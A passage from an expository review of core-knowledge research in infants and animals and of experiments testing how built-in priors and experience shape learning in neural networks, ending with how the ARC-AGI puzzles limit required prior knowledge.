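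| Forms | The shapes and uses of kinds of object, perhaps especially living things such as trees | Few studies so far |
| Agents | Beings that cause changes and act efficiently to reach goals | At 3 months, infants don't expect people to reach for objects rather than places |
| Social beings | Individuals who share attention and emotion and form lasting bonds | Newborns attend equally to the gaze of a human, a monkey and a sheep |

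Spelke gives the limits as much weight as the abilities, because an odd error that appears in several species and at several ages suggests a shared system. For example, in the 1980s Ken Cheng and Randy Gallistel showed rats where food was in a rectangular room, disoriented them, and let them search. The rats used the distances and directions of the walls but ignored obvious landmarks, such as a single white wall in a black room. Spelke and Linda Hermer were astonished that disoriented 18-month-olds did the same, although toddlers who had not been disoriented used landmarks. Adults use both the room's shape and landmarks. In a room without landmarks, many adults said they had guessed, but they had searched only the corners that fitted the room's shape.

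By Spelke's criteria, a core system is ancient, appears early, stays the same throughout life and represents abstract properties. It also runs automatically, outside awareness, and regardless of what the person believes. She argues that a system with some of these features will probably have the rest. For example, a system that many species inherited from a distant ancestor has to work in many habitats, so it is likely to represent abstract properties such as distance and solidity, which are useful in all of them. To show that an ability is innate, she relies on finding it at birth, or at an animal's first encounter with the relevant things, before the animal could have learned from them.

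### Looking times, newborns and animals

Most of the evidence from infants consists of looking times. Infants gradually lose interest in a display that repeats, and look longer again when they notice a change. Philip Kellman and Spelke used this in 1983 to test whether four-month-olds see a partly hidden object as complete. They showed the infants a straight rod behind a box that left only its two ends visible. Once the infants were looking less, they removed the box and alternated between showing one complete rod and two short rods with a gap between them. An infant who had seen the rod as continuing behind the box should find the two short rods more novel.

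When the rod had been stationary, the infants' looking time increased equally for both displays, so they apparently had no expectation about the hidden part. When the visible ends had moved back and forth together, the infants looked longer at the two short rods. In a later experiment, the researchers also moved the infants' chairs. Infants treated the rod as one object when it was actually moving, even if it moved with the chair and its image stayed still in their visual field. They did not treat it as one object when only the chair moved.

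Other experiments test for a violation of expectation by showing a baby one ordinary event and one that breaks a rule. A longer look at the second suggests the baby expected the rule to hold. Fei Xu and Susan Carey (1996) had a toy duck and a shoe appear in turn from opposite sides of a screen, then removed the screen. Ten-month-olds were no more surprised to see one object than two, though they had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different. With two screens and a visible gap between them, infants did look longer at a single object, because nothing had crossed the gap.

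Some of the best evidence on whether people are born with a sense of number comes from newborns, who have had very little time to learn. Véronique Izard and colleagues (2009) played sequences of 4 or 12 syllables to babies at most a few days old, while showing them pictures of 4 or 12 objects. The babies looked longer at the pictures that matched the sounds in number. They did the same with 6 and 18, but not with 4 and 8. Since sounds have no colour or area, the babies could not have matched them to the pictures by appearance. They may still have matched a general sense of "a lot" or "a little" rather than number.

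This approximate sense of number sharpens with age. Six-month-olds can distinguish numbers in a ratio of 2 to 1. When nine-month-olds see five of ten hidden objects come out from behind a screen, they look longer if ten are still there. Exact judgments of small numbers come from the object system, which tracks about three things at once.

Researchers can also withhold experience from animals. Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk raised rats in the dark and put them on a "visual cliff", a platform with a shallow drop on one side and a deep drop on the other, both covered by glass. The rats avoided the deep side the first time they saw it. Kittens raised in the dark at first walked onto both sides, but began to avoid the deep side after a few days in the light, although the glass had held them every time. Newly hatched chicks, whose visual experience researchers can control completely, keep track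 of objects that go out of sight.

### The case against innate knowledge

Jeffrey Elman and five colleagues argued in *Rethinking Innateness* (1996) that an early ability need not reflect innate knowledge. They distinguished between innate representations, architecture and timing. An innate representation would be a detailed pattern of connections between neurons that encodes a particular piece of knowledge, like preset weights in a neural network. Innate architecture would resemble the layout of a convolutional network, and timing concerns when each part of the brain develops. They thought genes fix much of the brain's architecture and timing but very few representations in the cortex.

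One of their reasons was that the genome contains far too little information to specify each of the cortex's trillions of connections. Another was that the cortex is flexible. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the region that normally handles hearing, that region began to respond to visual patterns.

A weak bias can also produce rich knowledge if the environment is reliable. Newly hatched chicks prefer to look at anything that has roughly the head and neck of a bird. In a farmyard this is usually their mother, so they soon learn what she looks like through a separate process. Someone who first tested the chicks a few days later might wrongly conclude that they were born knowing what a hen looks like.

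This argument is strongest against studies of older infants, and weaker against the number experiment with newborns and the cliff experiment with rats. A four-month-old who is awake for nine hours a day has had about 1,000 hours to watch things move. Researchers have since trained networks on video, and on the views available to newborn chicks, to find out how much of this knowledge could come from experience.

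Constructivists, following Jean Piaget, believe that infants build concepts gradually by acting on things. Piaget observed that babies younger than about eight months don't search for a toy after someone covers it, and concluded that they had no concept of a lasting object. Looking-time studies seemed to refute him, since much younger infants look longer when a hidden object fails to reappear. But a constructivist can reply that looking longer requires less understanding than searching, since a baby might notice that a scene doesn't match what came before without having any idea that the hidden object still exists.

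Schmuckler and Adolph, who like Spelke studied under Gibson, question this method further in their commentary *How we know what babies know*. A standard looking-time study reduces everything a baby does to how long it looks. "Surprise" in these studies just means longer looking, and babies' faces often show no surprise. Researchers also accept longer looks at either new or familiar things as evidence that infants can tell them apart. Infants looked longer at what didn't fit in the rod experiment, but at what did fit in the number experiment. Either could be a real effect, but a researcher who doesn't predict a direction in advance has two chances to find an effect.

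Schmuckler and Adolph also cite a 2004 eye-tracking study that may explain the rod result. Infants who had looked at the visible parts of the moving rod later treated the two short rods as new, while infants who had looked at the box or the background did not. This makes visual exploration part of the explanation, but it doesn't rule out an innate expectation, because a baby has to look at the rod before any expectation about it can apply. Newborns can do less than four-month-olds, since they see the rod as complete only in rapid stroboscopic motion, in which it jumps from place to place. Spelke takes this as a sign that the ability begins in an older part of the brain, beneath the cortex.

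Gibson herself came to believe that avoiding a cliff is learned. In later experiments without the glass, babies who had just begun to walk explored the edge of a drop and then stepped over it, and a researcher had to catch them. They could presumably see the depth, but they still had to learn how the drop related to their own bodies and skills, which were changing from week to week. So knowing how to respond to depth may be learned even if depth perception is innate.

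Some critics accept the early abilities but describe them differently. *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge* (2024) suggests that some of them may simply be mechanisms of vision and attention. Bai and colleagues, whose article Bownds (2025) introduced in *Core Perception*, likewise describe early reasoning as sophisticated perception. On this view, babies' priors are closer to biases built into how they see than to stored facts about the world. Such priors might help a person much less with a text puzzle than with the same puzzle shown as a picture.

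Liu and Xu (2024), in *Not all core knowledge systems are created equal*, cite studies in which adults and preschoolers revised basic principles about objects and agents after small amounts of counterevidence. These results are hard to reconcile with Spelke's claim that core systems stay the same throughout life. She faces a similar difficulty with experiments on continuous motion, some of which fail to replicate when infants watch recordings instead of real objects. She attributes these failures to editing, since things on a screen jump at every cut. If watching television changes what infants expect, then continuity is a preference that data can override.

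Other critics want a longer list. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, support innate concepts but find six systems too restrictive. The criteria may admit more than six, since the ability to learn abstract rules, for instance, also appears early and works automatically.

Developmental biologists object to the word "innate" because every trait develops through interactions between genes and surroundings. Daniel Lehrman warned in 1953 that raising an animal without a particular experience shows only that this experience is probably not directly involved in the trait's development. Rats raised in the dark, for example, can still touch things, move around and feel their own weight. The objection is correct, but Spelke's narrower claim still holds because the rats had no chance to learn from seeing a drop.

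Spelke also tentatively suggests how core knowledge might develop before birth. In fetal mice, the retina generates waves of activity that resemble the flow of images the animal will later see as it walks. Similar activity could simulate solid objects moving and colliding. The brain would then train itself on examples it had generated, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Elman and colleagues counted whatever arises from interactions within the organism as innate, so this process would qualify even though it involves a kind of learning.

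### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom tested infants' social knowledge by showing them a character that tried and failed to climb a hill. A helper then pushed it up, and a hinderer pushed it down. When the experimenters offered the infants the helper and the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents as part of ManyBabies, a project that runs the same infant study at many sites. They tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months and included 567 in the analysis. In the social condition, 49 percent chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 56 percent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither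 figure differed reliably from chance, and the two did not differ reliably from each other. They conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

This is strong evidence against a large preference for helpers in the hill experiment, and it weakens the case for an innate moral sense. But infants might still be able to tell helping from hindering and not care which character they get. Hamlin (2023), in *Core morality?*, argues from a wider set of studies that young infants do understand social goals. The laboratories also showed videos, whereas the infants in 2007 watched a live display.

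Spelke's theory does not depend on this preference. She doubts that infants understand most social actions before about ten months, and had suggested that they reach for the helper because it ends a run of failures and makes something new happen. But her explanation also predicts that infants will choose the helper, and in the larger study they didn't. This result does not affect the evidence on objects and number, except as a warning about small samples. The original experiment had 28 infants, and many classic infant studies are no larger.

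### Innate, early, universal and untaught

Knowledge is *innate*, as the term is used here, if it develops without experience of the things it concerns. It is *early* if it appears soon after birth, *universal* if all people have it, and *untaught* if they acquire it without instruction. Knowledge can have any of the last three properties without being innate, though people often treat all four as the same.

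Knowledge that appears early, in everyone, or with very little teaching may still be learned. Newborns respond differently to different languages because of what they heard in the womb. People everywhere know that the sun rises each day because they have all had the chance to see it. Children learn their first language with very little teaching, even in communities where adults rarely speak to infants and they must learn by overhearing. Innate traits can also appear late, as puberty does.

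The evidence for innateness varies across Spelke's list. It is fairly good for approximate number, because newborns succeed on tests of it, and for some expectations about objects, because newly hatched chicks show them. Many of the key experiments on agents start with infants at three months, and many of those on social relationships start at four months or later. By those ages, experience could have contributed to the abilities.

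ARC puzzles assume some prior knowledge, which Chollet's 2019 paper calls innate. The report on ARC Prize 2025, a contest based on the puzzles, says instead that children acquire it, typically before the age of four. The newer description is easier to defend. A puzzle might require counting seven squares exactly. According to Spelke, core number is only approximate beyond about three, so nobody is born able to do this, but many four-year-olds can.

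Whether knowledge is innate or learned in early childhood affects what the test holds equal. If the knowledge is innate and learning is counted from birth, it is part of a person's priors and required no experience. Building the same knowledge into a program gives the program the same advantage. If children acquire the knowledge by age four, it counts as experience when learning is counted from birth, and as a prior only when counting starts later. Counting it as experience can lower a person's score in Chollet's formula, because repeated exposures add to E, the experience term.

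An evaluator can still begin the comparison at the start of the test if every person and machine has the assumed knowledge by then. In that case, a model's pretraining counts as part of its prior, just as a person's childhood does.

An age limit is also a looser standard than innateness. By four, most children can talk, recognise pictures and play simple games, and what they know varies with their upbringing. A test that relies on what children know by then must use only what they all share, so its designers need evidence that the knowledge is universal, whether or not it is innate. That evidence is enough for comparing adults with trained models on new puzzles, but comparing a newborn with a network with random weights would require knowing what is innate.

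## Experiments that remove, install or match priors

Researchers can't remove the priors people are born with, but they can control other parts of the comparison between people and machines. They can keep people from using some of what they know, give an animal and a network the same experience, or build a chosen prior into one of two otherwise identical networks. They can also test whether a network can learn from data something that infants may be born knowing. No experiment so far has controlled everything at once, so the differences each one left uncontrolled matter as much as its scores.

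### Taking priors away from players

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, 2018) built a simple platform game and then redrew it so that players' prior knowledge no longer helped. The player uses the arrow keys to climb ladders, avoid spikes and a pink monster, pick up a key and take it to a door. Nobody told the players the goal. Every redrawn version kept the same layout, rewards and shortest route. A new group of 120 people, recruited online, played each one.

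| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures fill the empty space, so players can't see where they can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures are misleading (the monster looks like a coin, the key like a spike) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
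| Textures fill the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures, and decoy blocks cover every platform | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are hidden | about 20 | about 40 |

In the original game nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of 120 did. With all the cues hidden, players moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish only by memorizing the level. Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, was much less disruptive, as was reversing the arrow keys. Either change raised the finishing time to about 3 minutes.

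Dubey and colleagues conclude that two general priors, that things that stand out are worth visiting and that things that look alike behave alike, matter more than specific ones, such as that keys open doors. The totals in the table seem to support this, but the two slowest partial versions each remove two priors. Decoy blocks added 3.4 minutes to the version with plain blocks, and varied platforms added 2.9 minutes to the version with filled-in space. Plain blocks alone had added 2.5 minutes to the original game, and filled-in space alone had added 2.9. Judged by the minutes each change added, the four priors matter about equally. Comparing ratios instead reverses the ranking.

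This also weakens the paper's suggestion about child development. The researchers point out that infants seem to acquire these priors in the order of their importance in the game, starting with a basic notion of objects at about two months. But the experiment doesn't firmly establish that order of importance.

The redrawn games might have slowed people down only because they were visually more complex. To check this, the researchers ran a learning agent on a smaller game with similar changes, since the full game was too hard for the agents of 2018. The agent started without knowledge of games and explored through a programmed "curiosity" about situations it couldn't yet predict. Hiding the meaning of objects, their distinctness or the places to walk made no significant difference to it, so visual complexity probably doesn't explain why people slowed down. But the agent needed nearly twice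 as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption that similar patches of an image mean similar things. The control therefore had a prior of its own. The move counts are averages over successful runs only.

On one small game, forty people needed about 3,000 key presses, and another forty needed about 6,500 after Dubey and colleagues repainted it to remove familiar cues. The agent needed about 4 million in both cases, so the repainting cut people's advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. The 4 million figure comes from one older agent, and the researchers expected later agents to need fewer moves. The remaining gap could come from priors that the repainting didn't remove, such as gravity, the arrow keys and the expectation that a game has a goal, or from a better way of learning.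 The experiment can't separate the two because nobody can remove every prior from an adult.

The priors the study removed count as priors only if we start from the moment a player first sees the game. People have to learn, for example, that a key opens a door. Priors can also hurt performance. In another small game, a princess was in plain view and rewards were hidden. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

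### Raising chicks and networks on the same views

Researchers can also match experience instead of removing priors. This is nearly impossible with human infants but possible with chicks, which can see and walk soon after hatching. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) used results from an earlier experiment by Justin Wood. He hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber where two of the walls were screens. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one that turned through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to what they see early in life, so in the second week Wood showed this object from a new angle on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other, and measured which one the chick stayed near. Wood chose objects for which changing the angle could alter the image more than changing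 the object, but the chicks still recognised theirs from all 11 new angles.

The researchers then rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and moved a simulated chick around inside it. They recorded 80,000 images in each of the four versions of the chamber that the real chicks had lived in, and used them to train vision transformers from random weights. A vision transformer is a network that divides an image into patches and learns which ones to relate to each other, without the assumptions about neighbouring pixels that a convolutional network has. Engineers usually train such networks on millions of varied images, but these saw a single object. They learned by making their internal descriptions of two images more similar if the images were less than a third of a second apart.

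All the trained networks did as well as the chicks or better, although the smallest did somewhat worse than the larger ones. Untrained networks did worst, and scores rose as the number of training images went from 1,250 to 10,000 to 80,000, so the ability depended on the training images as well as the design. Earlier experiments in the same laboratory had found that convolutional networks could also learn the task, which left open whether their built-in assumptions about images were responsible. In the new comparison, the convolutional networks beat the main transformer by 7.3 percent, which suggests that those assumptions help but that a network can learn the task without them.

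The networks had help that the chicks did not. A network can't walk over to a screen, so the researchers froze it and trained a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart from its internal descriptions. In the main test, they trained the classifier on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of angle and tested it on the twelfth. The chicks never received labels and had seen their object from only one range. Pandey and colleagues report that the classifier still performed on par with the chicks when it was also restricted to one range. With no labels at all, the network scored above chance, a weaker result.

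The amount of experience is also hard to match, because nobody knows how many "images" a chick sees. The researchers suggest ten a second, or about 430,000 on the first day if the chick sleeps for half of it. At that rate, it would see about 3 million in a week. The networks had only 80,000 different images, about two and a quarter hours' worth, but went through them 100 times, for 8 million viewings. By this rough count, the networks had fewer distinct views than a chick but more chances to learn from them. They also received their images passively, whereas a chick chooses where to look.

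The experiment did not match priors. A chick hatches with whatever evolution and growth in the egg have given it. Because the network began with random weights, the result shows that a learner doesn't need built-in knowledge of objects to recognise one from a new angle after a very restricted upbringing. But the network's training method was based on the assumption that what is in view rarely changes from one moment to the next, and the researchers chose it partly because chicks appear to rely on timing when they learn to see. "Generic" therefore means that the network had no stored knowledge of objects, though it did have a structural bias suited to a world where objects persist.

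### Words from one child's recordings

Head-mounted cameras make a looser version of this comparison possible with children. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of recordings from a camera worn by one boy between the ages of 6 and 25 months, to see how much a fairly generic learner could learn about which words go with which things. According to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*, the recordings contained more than 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

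The network had one part for images and another for words. Training moved its description of a frame closer to its description of the words spoken at that moment, and further from its descriptions of other utterances. If "ball" is often spoken when a ball is in view, the descriptions of the word and the object end up close together. In the test, the network had to choose which of four pictures from the child's world matched a given word. It was right 61.6 percent of the time across 22 common categories, compared with 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a vast collection of captioned images from the internet, scored only 66.7 percent on the same test, so some of the pictures must have been hard for anyone to label.

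*On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026) extended the work from one child to three, with about 500 hours of video and speech transcribed by software. A network trained on different videos of the first boy scored 57.1 percent on the original test, so the networks were not just remembering particular scenes. On a new test with 41 categories, networks trained and tested on the same child scored 51, 49 and 43 percent. The lowest score was for a girl whose parents often talked about things that weren't in front of her. Changing the part of the network that handled words made little difference, which suggests that the recordings mattered more than the network's design.

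The networks' knowledge was tied closely to each child's surroundings. When Vong and Lake tested them on photographs of ordinary objects against a white background, the network trained on the first boy's recordings scored about 36 percent. The other two scored about 30 and 28 percent, barely better than guessing. The children's recordings contained the names of all the objects. These results suggest that the recordings contain enough information to link common nouns to familiar scenes, but that these networks learned much less that would transfer to new scenes.

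The recordings resemble a child's experience, but there are far fewer hours of them. The original 61 hours were only about 1 percent of the boy's waking hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*. The network had two advantages over the boy. It received speech as separate written words, while an infant must first find the words in a stream of sound, and it could go through the same recordings up to 100 times. However, the networks learned from still frames and could not point at things, ask for them or pick them up.

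### Training on child-sized text

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, matches language models to children only in the number of words they learn from. Entrants train models on fewer than 10 million words in one division and fewer than 100 million in another, a range meant to be realistic for a child. Ordinary large models train on trillions (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues announced a fourth round that adds Dutch and Chinese to English.

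The type of text did not closely match a child's input, at least in the first round. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) notes that only 39 percent of that text was of a kind that a child might plausibly encounter. The rest came from sources such as Wikipedia.

Reducing the data also makes the learner's priors matter more. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that a model trained on a child's amount of text is "dominated by its inductive bias", which comes from its architecture, training method and initial weights. As in the oatmeal example, a good BabyLM score is therefore evidence about the text and the design together. Competition makes the design harder to discount, because entrants keep adjusting their models to do well on particular grammar tests and can use what they learn from one round in the next.

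The challenge has an engineering aim, to make training cheaper, and a scientific aim, to learn about children. Engineers can use any bias that raises the score, but psychologists need one that children might share, and they have to support that claim with evidence from outside the competition. A low score might mean that children are born knowing something about grammar, or only that they learn from sights, sounds and conversations that are missing from a text file.

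### Building a prior into a network

If priors matter so much when data is scarce, it would help to choose the prior and observe its effect. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* by copying a Bayesian model's prior into a neural network.

They first specified a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" allows AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, a pattern similar to the repeated phrases in "under the vase on the table in the library". A program builds such rules at random from a short list of basic operations, and gives rules that use fewer operations a higher probability. The prior therefore favors languages that are simple to describe with those operations.

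Next they turned the prior into data. The program drew languages according to their probabilities, and then drew example strings from each language.

The last step used meta-learning to find good initial weights. Each round takes two sets of strings from one language, trains a copy of the network on one set, and measures the copy's errors on the other. The procedure then adjusts the original network's weights so that a fresh copy would learn that language better. After 25,000 rounds, the original network can learn many such languages quickly. McCoy and Griffiths used an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, because the method worked less well on transformers.

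They compared this network with one that had the same architecture and learned each new language in the same way, but started from random weights. On 56 formal languages, the randomly initialized network needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner to reach a given score. The network with the installed prior needed about as many as the Bayesian learner. It took at most five minutes for each language, while the Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days.

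They also checked that they had installed the intended prior and not just a generally helpful one. When they removed repetition from the list of basic operations and reran the procedure, the new network did much worse on languages that need repetition. This control is a strength of the study because few experiments on priors can remove one component and leave the rest in place.

In a harder test, both networks learned from 8.6 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. They were scored on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Perplexity was 19.66 with the prior and 19.75 without it, a statistically reliable but tiny difference. The difference could be much larger with less text. In the 2023 preprint by McCoy and Griffiths, small networks trained on one thirty-second of the text reached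 51.2 with the prior and 57.4 without it.

The prior had a clearer effect on sentences with several nested phrases, which the network with the prior usually tracked better as the nesting got deeper. But the prior did not always affect English as intended. McCoy and Griffiths expected that one basic operation, which coordinates distant parts of a string, would make the network more likely to predict that a sentence would resemble the one before. The network did show this tendency more strongly, but just as much when they left that operation out. They conclude that the method installs the chosen bias reliably for languages like those in the meta-learning, and less predictably for others.

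Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors..."*, argue that the procedure only gives the network a favourable starting point and does not install a prior. A Bayesian prior is a distribution over all hypotheses, and it continues to count against unlikely ones throughout learning. The network has just one set of initial weights, and once it starts learning a new language, its training rewards only a close fit to the examples.

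The original study stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network's predictions for new strings got worse, most clearly for languages in which few of the test strings had appeared in training. They also tested a language in which each string is some number of A's followed by the same number of B's. After training on 1,000 examples with at most 16 A's each, the network had a perfect score by the original measure, which considers only the 25 most common strings. But it correctly predicted where a string should end only up to 38 A's, and training on 100,000 examples raised that limit only to 45. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, which works for any number of A's.

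This dispute is partly about what "prior" means. If a prior is whatever a learner brings to a task, then favourable initial weights are one, but they differ from a Bayesian prior in how repeated data affects them. A Bayesian learner that sees the same ten strings again, and knows they are the same ones, does not update its beliefs. A network changes a little on every pass, so repetition alone can gradually remove a bias that exists only in its initial weights.

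Well and colleagues accept that the method may be a good way to find initial weights, so the objection does not undermine the basic comparison between the two networks. It does weaken the claim that the network generalizes like a Bayesian learner, and it means the tenfold saving depends on a lenient score. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* objects to a different claim, that networks with such a prior can learn English rapidly. The small difference on the full English text gives that claim little support.

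The networks had the same design and were trained in the same way on the same examples of each new language. They differed in whether they had first been through 25,000 rounds of practice, which count as prior or as experience depending on whether learning is measured from after the practice or before it. McCoy and Griffiths use meta-learning only to build the model, and don't claim that people acquired their biases this way.

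### Learning physics from video

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest recent challenge to the idea that machines need built-in core knowledge. The researchers gave networks a violation-of-expectation test like those psychologists give to infants. Each test uses two videos that are identical except that one contains an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Instead of looking time, which psychologists measure in infants, the researchers measured prediction error, the gap between what the network predicted and what followed. They counted an answer as correct if the error was larger for the impossible video, so guessing would be right half the time.

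The network they studied, V-JEPA, learns by filling in missing sections of videos. One part of the network turns video into an abstract description, and another predicts the description of the missing section, rather than its pixels, from the rest of the video. This lets the network leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. No one trained it to recognise impossible events or built in the assumption that the world contains objects.

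V-JEPA chose correctly in 98 percent of pairs on one set of tests, 66 percent on a second and 62 percent on a third. Untrained copies with random weights scored close to chance overall, so the design alone did not produce the ability. This control was necessary because some of the tests contain superficial clues. On one test of whether objects need support, untrained networks were right 58 percent of the time and trained ones 98 percent.

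The results varied a good deal with the physical principle. A slightly smaller version of V-JEPA did well at detecting when objects vanished, jumped from place to place or changed shape, but it was no better than an untrained network at detecting when one solid object passed through another or when a collision went wrong. The researchers suggest that collisions are rare in the training videos, or that a learner may have to handle objects to understand how they interact. For each principle and each model, they also chose how much of the video to show before each prediction so as to get the best score, so the figures are an upper limit on what these networks would score without that tuning.

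The main training collection held 15 years of video, mostly tutorials on things like cooking. Performance stayed high when the network was trained on 1,289 hours of it, and even with 128 hours the network was right more than 70 percent of the time. A four-month-old has been awake for about 1,000 hours, far more than 128. But the researchers kept total training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of viewing, so the network went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times. An infant sees each moment once, though it may replay some in memory or sleep.

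The choice of videos also mattered, since the network stayed near chance when trained only on short clips of simple hand movements. Tutorials differ from what a baby sees because people film and edit them to make actions clear. Garrido and colleagues suggest training on recordings from infants' own point of view as a next step. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues that watching may not be enough, whatever the videos.

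Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics without "hardwired *core knowledge*". Their evidence supports this for the principles that the network learned, but it doesn't show that the network had no useful priors. A rival network that predicted pixels, and learned from different videos, scored only slightly above an untrained one. If the difference comes from what the networks predict and not from the videos, then much of the first network's success depended on predicting abstract descriptions, which was a choice people made. The researchers also tested two general models that answer questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, which did little better than chance. Both date from 2024, so their scores don't show how well current models would do.

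### Two inferences that do not follow

Such results from networks can show only that some learner could acquire an ability from certain data, not that infants also learn physics from experience. The same ability can have different origins. For example, some networks learn image filters that engineers build into others.

A successful network does weaken what linguists call the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that people must be born with some piece of knowledge because nobody could learn it from the experience available. The more closely the network's data and learning resemble a child's, the more it weakens the argument. The head-camera networks are fairly strong evidence in terms of data, at least for common nouns. V-JEPA is weaker evidence because it needed thousands of passes through edited videos.

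Similar mistakes would be better evidence than similar scores that infants learn about objects as V-JEPA does. If they did, we would expect both to find the same principles easy and hard. The evidence so far suggests otherwise. V-JEPA readily detected changes of shape behind a screen but missed violations of solidity. On Spelke's account, solidity is part of the core system for objects, while ten-month-olds don't use differences in shape to work out how many objects a screen is hiding. The tests differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it gives some reason to think that infants and the network acquired their expectations in different ways.

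What a network can learn also doesn't invalidate evidence from an animal's first encounters. A network that learned to recognise drops from video would show that rats could in principle learn this by looking, but the rats raised in the dark had no chance to do so before they were tested on the visual cliff.

The fact that infants have built-in knowledge also doesn't show that machines need it. An animal has to cope with the world soon after birth, when it has had little experience, and it might die if it had to learn about cliffs by falling off them. Engineers can train a network on years of video before anyone relies on it, and it can make its mistakes without harm. MuZero, for example, matched AlphaZero's performance without built-in game rules.

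Whether a machine needs a prior therefore depends on how much data it will have. In the largest networks that McCoy and Griffiths trained, the installed prior reduced perplexity by about 3 percent with half the English text and by less than half a percent with all of it. The benefit doesn't always shrink as data increases, since the prior also did little for large networks with very little text. McCoy and Griffiths suspect that a large network needs a certain amount of English before weights suited to strings of A's and B's become useful for real sentences.

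Dubey and colleagues recommended either building human-like priors into agents or having agents acquire them from earlier tasks. Their experiment supports the view that such priors greatly reduce the exploration needed, but it gives no reason to prefer building them in, because the human players had learned many of their priors.

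## ARC-AGI: a test that limits the knowledge required

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that people can solve with very little prior knowledge. Chollet published the first version, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, with his formula in 2019. Nobody can calculate the formula's term for priors, so he controlled priors through the choice of puzzles. A solver should need only a short list of basic ideas, and other knowledge should not help. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games, came out a year later. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, maintains all three and runs an annual contest.

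### A grid task and a game

A task in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In an invented example, each first grid might contain several shapes, and each second grid only the largest of them. The solver then sees a new first grid and must produce the second. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), an ARC-AGI-2 solver gets two attempts, and only an exactly correct grid counts. A random guess has almost no chance of being right, because ten colours can fill even a 10 by 10 grid in 10^100 ways.

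An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The foundation tells models that they are playing a game and should try to win, but doesn't tell them the rules or what counts as winning.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) describes several levels of a game called LS20. The player moves through a maze with a symbol, which rotates or changes colour when the player touches certain markers. The player must match the symbol to a target and reach the goal before running out of energy. One level has refuelling stations that work only once, and another has a marker that moves. The player has to discover all of this by trying things.

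The designers allow four kinds of prior knowledge:

- objects hold together, persist, and can collide or hide one another
- shapes have symmetries, holes, insides and outsides
- things can fall, keep moving and bounce
- some things act with a purpose

ARC-AGI tasks exclude letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". Most adults have the permitted knowledge, whether they were born with it or learned it.

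The games still depend on some knowledge not on the list. LS20 gives the player three lives, for example, and every game has levels that get harder. Someone who had never played a video game would have to work out these conventions as well as the rules.

### Controls on experience

The test also limits what a solver can learn beforehand. A grid task gives only a few examples, too few for a method that needs thousands. Each task has its own rule, so a lookup table of old answers doesn't help. The foundation also keeps many tasks private. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing models over the internet, and 55 fully private ones for the contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

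The designers checked that random play would rarely win a level, except the opening ones, which serve as tutorials. They also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

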